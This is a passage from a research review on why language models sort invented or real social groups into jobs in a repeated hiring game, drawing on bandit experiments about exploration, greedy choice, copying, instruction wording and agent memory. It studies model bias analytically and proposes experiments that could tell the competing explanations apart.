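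When the model answers directly, temperature affects the choice of group itself, but raising it may not weaken a strong preference much. Suppose each group's name is a single token, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives its favorite a 97% chance and each of the other three groups 1%. At 1.5, the favorite's chance falls only to about 88%. If the favorite starts at 99.9%, it falls to about 98.6%, so the model would still hire almost entirely from that group.

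When a model writes out its reasoning, a higher temperature may change the words without changing the decision. To see how Mixtral's choice developed as it wrote, Rahn and colleagues stopped an answer after each token, had the model finish it 20 times, and counted how often it chose each button. In their example, the wording affected the choice early in the task but not by the seventeenth round. When they raised the temperature further, the model continued to favor one button until it could no longer produce valid answers.

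Higher temperatures did help in one case. Gurjar and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B chose the best option in 10% of rounds at a temperature of 0, 13% at 1.0 and 68% at 1.5. Its average reward rose from 0.41 to 0.52, slightly above that of a simple greedy program. Here, a random choice could uncover a better option, and its rewards would then make the model more likely to choose it again. In the hiring game, an occasional hire from another group doesn't uncover a better option, so the model may go back to the group it was already choosing. This could help explain why the same temperature had so little effect there, although the models were also different.

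Random choices can also keep a model from using what it has learned. When one planet was much better than the other, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 at a temperature of 2 switched after 51% of its failures and 32% of its successes. Its average winnings fell from 74 to 50 out of a possible 100. Useful exploration depends on which options remain uncertain, but temperature adds randomness regardless of that uncertainty.

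The temperature results are therefore a poor test of the exploration account. The account predicts that choosing groups more randomly will reduce bias, but in most of these experiments the higher temperature apparently did little to make the choice more random.

At a 90% success rate, written reasoning reduced sorting in most frontier models, but many of the reductions were not statistically significant, and every model still sorted far more than random assignment would. The reductions were larger at a 10% success rate, possibly because reasoning makes a model respond more to its results. Such a model would be more likely to stay with a favorite when most hires succeed and to look elsewhere when most fail. The account would predict both responses, but not which models need to write out their reasoning before they respond this way.

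| Prediction | Evidence from models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice leads to less even hiring and larger perceived differences than random assignment | Hiring was much less even than chance; no comparison of beliefs | Fits for choices, not tested for beliefs |
| Bias grows with the success rate | Sorting usually fell at 10%, but Llama 4 Maverick still scored 1.23 with direct answers | Fits in part |
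| An exploration bonus reduces bias | Almost all models hired more evenly than chance, with Gemini as the exception | Fits, but may only show that models follow a stated goal |
| Making groups unavailable reduces bias | None | Not tested |
| A prior bias speeds up settling and fixes which group benefits, and lasts only where success is common | Real groups tended to get the same jobs in every run; no test of speed or low success rates | Fits in part |
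| A longer task does not remove uneven choices | Preferences lasted in simple games; no SI for longer hiring games | Fits in simple games, not tested in the hiring game |

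## Why do language models explore so little?

Before anyone gave language models the hiring game, researchers had tested them on bandit problems with buttons or planets instead of applicants. The models showed the same pattern, settling early on one option and continuing to choose it. Many models therefore seem to explore too little in general, even when no social groups are involved. But the bandit research suggests several causes, and the exploration account describes only one of them.

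### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 five buttons to choose from. One paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. Most runs lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers counted the runs in which a model never pressed the best button in the second half. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 failed this way in half its runs. A greedy program failed in 48%, UCB in 2% and Thompson sampling in 1%.

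The team designed 32 versions of the prompt, and only one of the combinations of model and prompt they tried worked well. It used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, written reasoning, and a summary of each button's number of presses and average reward. In a longer test of 200 rounds, this combination failed in 3% of runs, compared with 12% when GPT-4 got the raw list of results instead of the summary. The standard hiring game gives models neither the hint nor the summary.

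GPT-5 still explored too little when it was given a summary of its past results. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly pass arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had used each agent and how well that agent had done. In most of the 30 runs, GPT-4, GPT-5 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B settled on one agent within a few of the 50 rounds, often the worse one. In more complex tasks, telling models to balance exploring and exploiting often worked less well than choosing partners at random.

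*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems with built-in traps. In one, the model searched a branching tree for the highest reward, but some branches started well and then stopped improving. With 60 queries, GPT-5 found 77% of the maximum reward, while a simple program found 97%. On another problem, with 48 queries, the gap was smaller, with GPT-5 at 78% and a simple program at 84%. Reasoning did not reliably help. With 36 queries in the tree, GPT-5 mini found 67% of the maximum without its reasoning mode and 53% with it.

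Other models did much better in easier conditions. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options with meaningless names such as "f4tjo5". In this version each option always gave the same reward, so trying each once was enough to find the best. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B lost about as little reward as UCB, but OLMo-3.1-32B lost two to three times as much.

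*Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested models whose only task was to explore, so exploring did not conflict with earning. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5% of the points of interest in three environments, compared with 49.3% for GPT-4.1. This shows that some models can explore widely when asked to, though they may not do so when asked for good results.

Some recent models still explore too little, particularly when results are noisy and the stated goal is reward. Both conditions hold in the hiring game. None of these experiments covers models released in the second half of 2026.

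### Four ways to end up with a favorite

Suppose a model has filled ten janitor jobs. Blues got eight and succeeded four times, yellows got two and succeeded both times, and reds and greens got none. A greedy model would pick a yellow next, because yellows have the best average. A model that copies the most frequent choice in its context would pick a blue. A third model might write that it should try a red or a green, then pick a yellow anyway. A fourth might conclude from those two successes that yellows suit all similar work, and hire them as cashiers and dishwashers too.

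The exploration account describes greedy choice and milder forms of reward-seeking, such as Thompson sampling. The other habits could produce the same lopsided hiring for different reasons. All these habits are hard to tell apart in the standard hiring game because when nine in ten hires succeed, the group with the most hires usually has a good record too.

**Greedy choice.** Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured how many of the available buttons Google's Gemma 2 models tried, using versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, when the models reasoned in writing, the smallest tried 40% of the buttons and the larger two tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after ten rounds and favored the best of those they had already pressed.

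To separate copying from greed (choosing the option with the best rewards so far), Schmied and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which one button appeared repeatedly, regardless of its reward. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time. The largest did so only 14% of the time, but it was greedy instead.

Larger models may not be free of this habit. Wang and colleagues tried to explain why models stayed with one of two equally poor planets by fitting a standard learning model to their choices. In it, the probability of choosing planet Y over planet X is

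1/(1 + e^−τ(V(Y) − V(X))),

where V is the estimated reward from each planet and τ measures how strictly choices follow the estimates. The researchers capped τ at 5, and nearly all the fitted values were at the cap, which they interpret as almost deterministic choice.

However, this formula does not fully explain the persistence. Suppose a model's estimate is 0.25 for its favorite planet, which is the true pay-off rate, and 0 for a planet it has never visited. With τ at its cap of 5, the formula predicts that it would still choose the unvisited planet 22% of the time. At the least random settings, the language models switched after only 3% to 9% of failures. Either their choices followed the estimates more strictly than the cap allowed, or they also tended to repeat choices regardless of reward. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a tendency to repeat choices to future versions of the learning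 model.

With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 pressed the button with the best average in only 52% of rounds, less often than Thompson sampling did (62%), so it was not simply greedy either. Yet it lost track of the best button about as often as the greedy program did.

A low success rate in the hiring game should help distinguish greedy choice from copying. A greedy model would leave a group that kept failing, unless its estimates for the other groups were even lower, while a copying model would keep choosing it. Llama 4 Maverick's strong sorting at a 10% success rate looks more like copying, but testing this would require checking its choices round by round.

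A language model can work out which option to explore and still not choose it. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma model to write out the UCB method, calculate each button's score and act on the result. It identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The exploration account doesn't explain this greedy-looking behavior well. In that account, a decision-maker stays with its favorite because it expects to lose out by trying something else, whereas this model had just calculated that it should try something else.

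*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) looks for a cause inside the network. The models it tested played Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Signals related to uncertainty and to the model's choice appeared in earlier layers than signals related to "empowerment", which is roughly how many further discoveries an element could lead to. Pan and colleagues conclude that models decide before taking this longer-term value into account.

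The order of the signals is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the later ones had no influence on the choice. The explanation applies only loosely to hiring, because hiring a yellow janitor doesn't open up new kinds of hires. If models do decide too early, reasoning before they answer should help, since each written word gives the network another pass through its layers. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that thinking raised models' deliberate exploration of uncertain options to human levels when pay-off rates stayed fixed, but not when they changed over time. GPT-5 mini's reasoning mode made its tree searches worse.

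**Generalizing from one or two cases.** Ordinary bandit problems are a poor test of this habit, because a model can't learn anything about one button from another's results. The best evidence comes from the refugee version of the hiring game. When Wu and colleagues also gave each refugee's age and education, the stratification index (SI) for ethnic groups fell by an average of 0.70. Adding hair color and tattoo shape instead lowered it by 0.42. Models seem to attribute early results to whichever features look relevant, so they rely less on ethnicity when they have other explanations.

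A more direct test would be to show a model one Tufa succeeding as a janitor, then ask how likely Tufas are to succeed as cashiers and as doctors. Comparing its answers with the predictions of Bai and colleagues' simulated agents would reveal whether the model generalizes more than the agents do.

### When failure does not count as bad news

Models' reactions also depend on how the task scores failure. Austin and colleagues fixed a model's first choice, varied the reward it received from −2 to 2, and recorded whether it then tried something else. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch when the reward was negative. Gemini showed this effect mainly in the clothing recommendation scenario, one of the three tested.

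The exploration account can explain this if models treat an untried option as worth about zero, so that any positive reward seems better than trying something new and any negative reward seems worse. The result matters for the hiring game because a failed hire there earns 0 points rather than a negative score. Scoring a successful hire as 0 and a failed one as −1 would leave the difference between success and failure unchanged, but might make models explore more. People in the two-bag experiment showed the opposite pattern, keeping the planted preference only when they were avoiding losses.

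### Do models learn from feedback as people do?

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated collecting evidence from using it. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players made between 2 and 15 test presses, which earned nothing, then named the unusual button. The 46 people who finished all their games were right about 61% of the time, close to the best models and not far below the optimal strategy's 67.8%.

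Longer reasoning mostly helped models interpret what they had seen. It reduced the losses from poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, but those from poor choice of presses by only 3.0. Several models used evidence at least as well as people did, but every model chose its test presses less well than people. The best strategy in this game was to keep testing the most likely button, so poor choices don't mean that the models explored too little. GPT-5 without extended reasoning had almost the opposite problem, since its presses hardly depended on what it had seen.

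*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash in games of 100 choices between two options. On average, the models chose the option that had paid more in the previous round 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and how it received its history, compared with 67% for people. These models gave too much weight to the latest result, while those in the planet game barely reacted to failure. One possible reason for this difference is that Horowitz and Plonsky's players also saw what the other option would have paid.

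Because of this full feedback, their experiment can't show whether models are prone to the hot-stove effect, the lasting avoidance of options that failed early. There seem to be no direct tests of this in models, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Models that rarely leave an option after a failure should seldom show the effect, but a model that overreacts to the latest result could show it strongly under selective feedback, because the bad result would remain the latest one for as long as the model avoided that option.

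A simple experiment could test whether a model shows the hot-stove effect. The model would choose between a safe option that always gives 5 points and a risky one that gives 10 points half the time and nothing otherwise. It would show the effect if it avoided the risky option when it was shown only the results of its own choices, but not when it was shown the results of both options.

A model may also learn differently from choices it makes itself. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) found that models gave unequal weight to better-than-expected and worse-than-expected outcomes after free choices, but equal weight after forced ones. This is a problem for the exploration account, which predicts that only the record of choices and outcomes matters, not who made the choices. That prediction roughly held for people but might not hold for models.

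### Do more capable models explore less?

Within each family that Wu and colleagues tested, newer and larger models sorted the groups more. When the models answered directly, Claude Sonnet 4's SI was 1.79, more than eight times Claude 3 Haiku's. Haiku's SI must therefore have been below 0.23, slightly under the 0.25 expected from random hiring.

A score that low doesn't show that Haiku explored well. Haiku could also have gotten an SI close to zero by ignoring the results, rotating through the groups, or giving nearly every job to one group, as a copying model would. Comparing the total number of jobs each group received would distinguish these possibilities.

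Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-4. When they asked it for a probability for each button and drew its choice from those probabilities, it pressed all five about equally often. It never stopped pressing the best button, but it also didn't use what it had learned to favor that button. Spreading choices evenly can be a sign of poor learning, and older models may look fairer in the hiring game for this reason.

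Wu and colleagues suggest that better models explore less because they draw more precise inferences from past outcomes and so favor groups that have succeeded in similar jobs, whereas a weaker model might choose at random. The bandit research supports part of this. The larger Gemma models responded to rewards, while the smallest mostly copied, and *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that newer GPT versions chose more consistently in a gambling task than older versions or people did.

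But "precise" is a doubtful description, because a precise reasoner would treat one success as weak evidence. Thompson sampling does, and the frontier models seem to have concentrated their hires more than it would. More capable models may respond more strongly to results without allowing for how few they have.

More capable models do not generally explore less. The larger Gemma models tried more buttons than the smallest. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) compared models' exploration with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that weak models in particular struggled to explore. In *Look Before You Leap*, Qwen2.5-7B covered 22.2%, and Claude Opus 4.5 covered about four times as much.

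These findings are compatible with the hiring results if capable models adapt more to the task, exploring when the task requires it and settling quickly when their first choices succeed. The exploration account would then predict that newer models sort more than older ones at a 90% success rate, but less at 10%. Wu and colleagues' published comparison of older and newer models covers only the 90% rate, so this prediction remains untested.

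The same newer models did better on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people in short scenarios. Many of the scenarios leave out the information needed to answer, which makes it possible to detect when a model relies on a stereotype. Wu and colleagues found that the models that looked fairest on BBQ tended to sort the groups most in the hiring game.

These results are compatible because BBQ tests inherited bias about familiar groups, one question at a time. A model can do well by recognizing that it doesn't have enough information. In the hiring game it has to choose someone, and its own earlier choices become the evidence. We can therefore infer little from a good BBQ score about the biases a model may form during a task. The correlation also doesn't show that making models fairer on BBQ causes them to sort more. Newer models could sort more because they are better at learning from context,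 while other improvements raised their BBQ scores.

### Training models to explore

Schmied and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behavior more likely. The models played many bandit problems and learned from their own written reasoning and the rewards that followed. The share of the ten buttons that the smallest model tried fell during the first 10,000 updates, but after 30,000 it was about 12 percentage points higher than before training. Training also halved how often this model copied, from 70% to 35%, when the history contained few repetitions, but it still copied often when there were many.

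Two additions worked better:

- An extra point during training for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.
- Training the model to imitate 32,000 games played by UCB brought its losses close to those of UCB itself.

Having models try every button once at the start also improved their performance greatly, without any training. The 27-billion-parameter model then performed almost as well as UCB, so it could use a good record but did not collect one on its own.

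Ordinary training for success at a task can reduce exploration. In *Look Before You Leap*, reinforcement learning aimed at completing tasks reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. Developers now train many models this way to work as agents, which may make some of them less inclined to explore.

There seem to be no hiring-game results for models trained to explore, and better bandit scores would not guarantee fairer hiring. When the groups are equally good at the jobs, rewarding a model only for good hires does not teach it to divide jobs evenly. Any improvement would have to carry over from training on problems in which the options differ.

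The kind of exploration also matters. A model that tried every group once in each type of job and then settled on favorites could still sort the groups into jobs far more than chance would. A model trained to imitate UCB should divide jobs more evenly among equal groups than one trained to imitate Thompson sampling.

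## Could something other than exploitation explain the results?

If the sorting has a cause other than exploitation, training models to explore would do little to reduce it. A model might associate the invented names with certain jobs before it hires anyone, or infer from the instructions that each group suits different work. It might also repeat its earlier assignments without generalizing about the groups. Some of these causes could work alongside exploitation, since a slight initial preference could determine which group a model tries first for a job, and early success could then lead it to keep choosing that group.

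### Did the models already link the names to jobs?

Invented names such as "Tufa" and "Weki" can still resemble words in a model's training data. Wu and colleagues give two reasons to think this did not matter. GASI was fairly high, so the groups' jobs changed from run to run. The models also showed little sign of sorting in their first choices, before they had seen any results.

To measure first choices, the researchers asked the five frontier models without built-in reasoning to fill a single vacancy. They ran this 20 times for each of the 20 jobs with every combination of model and prompt, then pooled each combination's 400 choices to calculate one SI.

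| Model | SI of first choices, direct prompt | SI of first choices, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.234 | 0.081 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.190 | 0.026 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.142 | 0.047 |
| GPT-4o | 0.104 | 0.059 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.036 | 0.037 |

Wu and colleagues compare these scores with the random baseline of 0.25 and conclude that the models started without any associations. But that baseline belongs to a 40-round game, in which each group gets about ten hires, and chance matters much less in larger samples. If a group's N hires fall at random across K job types, they contribute roughly

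(K − 1)/(2N ln 2)

to SI. With four job types, this gives 0.22 for 10 hires, close to the exact figure of 0.25, but only 0.02 for 100 hires. The pooled choices average 100 hires per group, so 0.02 is the right comparison. All ten scores are above it. Qwen with written reasoning is barely above, while Claude Sonnet 4 with direct prompts scored more than ten times as high. If each type of job had its own favorite group, Claude's score would mean that it picked the favorite about half the time instead of a quarter.

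The pooled scores have two other weaknesses. First, a model that always picked the first group on the list would score 0 despite its preference, and the instructions always list the groups in the same order. Second, the scores can be too high. If a model gave the same arbitrary answer every time it saw a particular job, its 400 choices would amount to only 20 independent ones, and its SI would be about 0.4. Claude may therefore have had fixed answers for particular jobs without linking any group to a whole type of job.

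The GASI evidence is also weak for Claude. With direct prompts, its SI was 1.79 and its GASI only 0.30. At that level of sorting, GASI would be about 0.7 if luck decided which group got which jobs. To show how GASI behaves, Wu and colleagues simulated runs that used one fixed matching of groups to job types with probability p and a random matching otherwise. Two runs then give a group the same type of job with probability p² + (1 − p²)/4, so

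GASI = 0.75 × (1 − p²).

Claude's GASI of 0.30 corresponds to a p of about 0.77, so its hiring resembles that of a model that used the same matching in about three-quarters of its runs. When Claude wrote out its reasoning, its GASI rose to 0.61, much closer to what luck would produce. The frontier models averaged 0.52, somewhat below the 0.6 to 0.7 that luck would produce at their average SI, so a few other models may have had milder preferences.

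Claude's first choices alone do not explain such a regular pattern. If it had picked a favorite group half the time and then stayed with its first pick, GASI would be about 0.67. The layout of the instructions may have contributed. They list four groups, then four rows of jobs. A model that matched each group to the row in the same position would produce the same pattern in every run, whatever the groups' names. Shuffling both lists between runs would test this.

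Gemini's results are the best evidence against an explanation based on prior associations. Its first choices were close to random with both kinds of prompt, yet it sorted the groups more than people did, so most of its sorting must have developed during the game. In other models, sorting usually fell when the success rate dropped to 10%. This is also evidence against prior associations, because a fixed link between names and jobs should persist through a run of bad hires. Nobody seems to have tested the first choices of o3, which sorted the most.

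### Inherited stereotypes about real groups

When the applicants were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, GASI ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Wu and colleagues interpret these low scores as a sign that the models were mostly reproducing existing stereotypes. By the same standard, Claude's score of 0.30 with invented groups would also suggest prior associations.

A low GASI shows that a pattern repeats, but not which one. It would be as low if a model consistently sent Asian applicants to domestic work and Hispanic applicants to software jobs, against the American stereotypes. Better evidence of inherited stereotypes comes from decisions that models make with no task history. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found biased decisions on 19. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend people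 with African, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names for clerical work and people with Caucasian names for supervisory posts. It also chose Ben over Julia to lead a management workshop, although it overwhelmingly disagreed with blunt statements such as "women are bad at managing people."

A model with such preferences could start the hiring game by matching groups to stereotypical jobs, and a 90% success rate would then seem to confirm its choices. The published results do not separate these initial preferences from the effect of task history. Running the first-choice test with real groups would show how much each contributed to the sorting.

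### Do the instructions encourage sorting?

A model in the hiring game can't ask for more information or decline to choose, so it must either use the applicants' groups or pick arbitrarily. The instructions mention that jobs may need different skills and offer a point when the person is a "perfect fit" for the job. Since there are four groups and four rows of jobs, a careful reader might suspect a puzzle in which each group suits one row.

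Even a slight suspicion of this kind would justify staying with the first group that succeeds. Suppose there might be a hidden match, in which the right group for a type of job succeeds 90% of the time and the others 10%. A model hires a Tufa as a lawyer, and the Tufa succeeds. If the hidden match exists, the chance that Tufas are the right group for such jobs has risen from 25% to 75%. Another Tufa would then succeed 70% of the time, and someone from another group only 17%. If the groups are equal, hiring another Tufa is no worse than hiring anyone else.

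Such a model would sort the groups almost perfectly, as o3 did. It would still be exploiting, and selective feedback would still hide that the groups are equal. But it would stay with a group because the instructions had encouraged it to predict differences between the groups. It would also switch groups when most hires failed, so the results at a 10% success rate cannot distinguish this explanation from a general tendency not to explore.

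Small changes in wording can greatly affect group bias in other tasks. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) put agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had them divide ten points between one member of each group. Revealing who belonged to which group made GPT-4.1 mini favor its own group by 6.2 points. When it could also keep points for itself, this effect fell to 1.8 points. Deleting only the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter.

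Chen's agents also favored their own group more after ten rounds in which members of each group tended to favor each other. This effect also depended on how the instructions were worded, at least in weaker models. In GPT-4.1 mini, it was 3.8 points with the original instructions and disappeared when Chen rewrote them in plain prose. Nine stronger models showed a substantial effect with all four wordings. The hiring results may therefore hold across different wordings in the stronger models, but other researchers would need to vary the instructions to find out.

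Wu and colleagues changed the game's story to refugees and conscripts, but both versions still presented four groups and four categories. A stricter test would remove the remark about skills, put the jobs in one shuffled list and tell the model that every group is equally qualified. A model that accepted this would have no reason to keep favoring one group. If it still sorted the groups by job, the hints could not be the main cause, and copying or a habit of repeating early successes would be more likely.

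### Giving applicants other features

One objection is that the models had no information except people's groups. Wu and colleagues addressed this in the refugee version by giving the models other information. SI averaged 1.13 when the model knew only each applicant's ethnic group.

| Information added | Average fall in SI for ethnic groups |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
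| Hair color | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair color and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

The program drew every feature at random for each applicant, and none affected success. Age and education had a larger effect than hair color and tattoo shape, apparently because the models treated them as more relevant to whether a refugee would settle well. The number of possible descriptions does not explain the difference. Age and education allow twelve combinations (four ages and three education levels), as do hair color and tattoo shape (four colors and three shapes).

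Still, hair color and tattoo shape together produced 60% as large a reduction as age and education did. Much of the original sorting therefore seems to depend on having nothing else to tell applicants apart. This limits what we can infer from the hiring game about recruitment, where a model would normally have a résumé. The concern remains, though, because Gemini and Claude still had an SI of around 0.7, well above chance, with the more relevant features.

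Models may also have a new bias even if SI for ethnic groups falls. Suppose a model began sending college graduates to Toronto and people without a high-school diploma to Iqaluit. Because the program assigned education independently of ethnicity, the ethnic SI would fall to about the level of chance, even though the model was now sorting refugees by education. Calculating SI for each added feature would show whether the models had become fairer or had only switched to sorting by a different feature.

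Agents in Chen's experiments could see how each person had behaved in earlier rounds, which is more useful information about individuals than the refugee version provides. When a member of their own group had been stingy and a member of the other group generous, eleven of fifteen OpenAI models favored the generous one, while the four smallest favored their own group. A similar hiring test would have agents choose between an applicant from a favored group with a poor work record and an applicant from a neglected group with a good one.

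### Do models form impressions or only habits?

A model may assign Tufas to legal jobs throughout a run because it is continuing the pattern in its context, without forming any impression of Tufas. Uneven hiring alone therefore can't support the exploration account's claim about false impressions.

The human experiments measured impressions directly, through ratings and imagined hires. Gao and Bai also asked people to divide 100 hypothetical places among groups based on how productive they thought each group was. Their experiment with GPT-4o had no equivalent step.

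In the version where the groups really differed, Wu and colleagues asked models which group was most likely to succeed at a job. The models named the best group about as often as they would have by guessing. One result suggests that GPT-4o had learned something. After 80 rounds with written reasoning, it named the worst group only 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. But this is one result among many, and in the other three combinations of model and prompt, the models named the worst group about 21% to 25% of the time.

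The question is also a poor way to detect an impression. The model must name a group even if it has formed no impression, and it can do so by finding the group it hired most often for similar jobs. Comparing its answers with its record would help detect this copying, which would be the likelier explanation if the model named its most frequent hire even when another group had done better. Asking the model to estimate a success rate out of 100 and give its confidence would be better still, because the answers could distinguish a low estimate of a group from a lack of information about it.

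A model's written reasons do not settle the question either. In pilot tests, Gao and Bai saw some agents cycle through the candidates in order and describe this as continued exploration, while others stayed with one option and ignored evidence that another was better. The agents' explanations sounded plausible but were often inconsistent, and the researchers suspected that the agents did not understand the task. The researchers then tested thirteen combinations of model, temperature and prompt in a simple four-option game. Only three balanced exploring and exploiting well, and all three used GPT-4o with a temperature of 0 and a summary of past results. GPT-4o's fairly even hiring in the main experiment therefore came from a setup the researchers had selected partly because it explored.

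Better evidence that models can form a group preference from a record they did not create comes from *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models 39 statements about two animal communities. The statements described 18 good and 8 bad actions by one community and 9 good and 4 bad by the other, so the proportions were equal. When asked to choose a teammate, most models picked the community with fewer statements significantly less than half the time. People showed the same tendency more weakly, choosing that community in more than 40% of cases.

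This resembles Fiedler's pseudocontingency, the false link people make between a frequently seen group and frequent successes. It doesn't depend on reward-seeking, so it could contribute to bias in the hiring game even if a model's choices became uneven for another reason. A choice between two communities can also make a tiny preference look large. An agent that starts with the flat expectations of Bai and colleagues' 2022 model would estimate 68% good actions for the first community and 67% for the second. If it always picked the higher estimate, it would choose the first every time, even though neither estimate was far wrong. Ratings of each community would show whether the models' estimates differed widely.

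A model may also reject a stereotype when asked about it directly and still make decisions that fit it, as GPT-4's choice between Ben and Julia suggests. Researchers would therefore need both the model's stated estimates and its choices about new applicants. To test whether the preference extends beyond the original assignments, they could give a copy of the model the same record and ask it to assign a different set of jobs.

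### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Language models make some experiments possible that would be hard or impossible with people. Researchers can restart a model from exactly the same context, change one line and compare its next choice. The explanations predict different results:

| Change | If the model learns from rewards | If it already links names to jobs | If it copies its assignments |
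|---|---|---|---|
| Turn an early success into a failure | It becomes less likely to choose that group | Little change | Little change |
| Swap two groups' names throughout the record | Its choices swap too | Its choices may stay with the same names | Its choices swap too |
| Show it a record of random hires | Any favorites follow the luck of the outcomes | The same groups get the same jobs each time | It hires fairly evenly |

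The first change would be especially informative. In the simple exploration model, turning a lone success into a failure cuts the chance of choosing the same group again from 40% to 10%. The drop would be larger in a model that assigned a high probability to a hidden match, and a copying model would show no drop. Researchers could measure the probability of each answer directly in models that provide it, and repeat the choice many times in those that don't. There seem to be no published results for any of these changes in the hiring game.

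In Bai and colleagues' control condition, people watched the mayor hire at random. Nobody seems to have run this condition with models, or a yoked version in which one model reads another's record. If only the record matters, a model that reads another model's sorted hires should form the same preferences as the model that made them. The instructions would have to make clear whose choices they were, because a model might treat a mayor's hires as an example to follow.

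The nearest equivalent is Chen's scripted histories, which the experimenter wrote instead of letting the agents produce them. All fifteen OpenAI models showed almost no favoritism after a history in which everyone shared equally, and they favored the other group after a history in which their own group had favored it. GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies when the agents created their own history, but it responded strongly to a scripted history of favoritism. A model that shares equally when creating its own history can therefore still become biased when given an uneven one.

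These results show that models can acquire group preferences from records that others wrote, but not that they do so by learning which group performs better. Chen's records contained gifts between group members, and Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to the behavior they saw. Conformity could also affect hiring if a model treated its earlier assignments as accepted practice. Researchers could separate conformity from learning by keeping every assignment in a hiring record the same and moving the failures from one group to another.

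Another missing test would replace the groups of people with four brands of machine or four kinds of seed, and the jobs with tasks or types of soil. Bandit experiments with buttons and planets have shown that models settle on favorites outside social settings, but those games had only one kind of task, so they could not produce sorting. Mai and colleagues included a comparison with companies, and most models preferred to invest in the company with more reports, though this may have been because they expected a larger company to be safer.

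If models sorted machines as strongly as they sorted people, the cause would probably be a general habit of learning or choosing, as the exploration account proposes. If they sorted machines less strongly, that would suggest that they bring assumptions about social groups to the hiring game even when the names are new. If they sorted machines more strongly, that would suggest that training models to treat people fairly already reduces the bias.

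## What happens when agents carry memories from one task to the next?

The hiring game gives a model an unusually good record. Its context contains every hire it has made, each outcome arrives immediately, and no other agent adds to the list. An agent that works for months can't keep everything in its context, so developers often give it long-term memory, which is a store outside the model. Software copies selected entries from this store back into the context. The agent may save a summary instead of the events, see only a few past cases at a time, or read what other agents wrote. In hiring, it may also wait months to learn how a hire turned out, or never find out.

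Each of these differences changes what an agent can learn from its own choices, so the exploration account makes a prediction about each. Researchers have tested few of these predictions. In most of the closest experiments, someone else supplied the agent's evidence, so the results can show how memory affects an agent's choices but not how those choices limit what enters its memory.

### Notes that leave out the numbers

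Suppose an agent has hired one red accountant, who failed, and thirty green accountants, of whom twenty failed. It could write "does poorly here" about both groups. If it started with the flat expectations in Bai and colleagues' 2022 model, even its estimates of the two success rates would be almost the same, at 33% and 34%.

The amount of evidence about the two groups is very different, though, and Thompson sampling uses that difference. If the agent's favorite group has succeeded in nine of ten hires, the agent would draw a higher value for reds than for the favorite about once in 26 choices, and for greens about once in 1,000. Reds would soon get another chance. An agent that reads only its note has no reason to treat the two groups differently, so the account implies that notes without counts should make false impressions last longer. Including counts need not make a note longer. The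 summaries that helped GPT-4 explore in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' bandit experiments included such counts.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a lesson written after one unlucky result changes a model's next decision. The experiment ran in October 2026 on 11 recent models and used 256 invented settings. Each setting had a recurring task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could both do it. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its past runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%.

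A script chose a tool for one more run and set the outcome. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, following instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. In a new session, the same model received the lesson, the complete log and the latest result, and chose a tool for the next run. The table shows what happened after the better tool failed by chance.

| What the memory contained | Share of models' choices that went to the worse tool |
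|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson written from a success | 0.4% |
| A lesson written from the failure | 11.6% |
| The same, with a reminder to judge the decision by what was known beforehand | 7.5% |
| The same, with one instruction for successes and failures and an option to change nothing | 3.1% |
| A bare order to use the worse tool | 17.6% |

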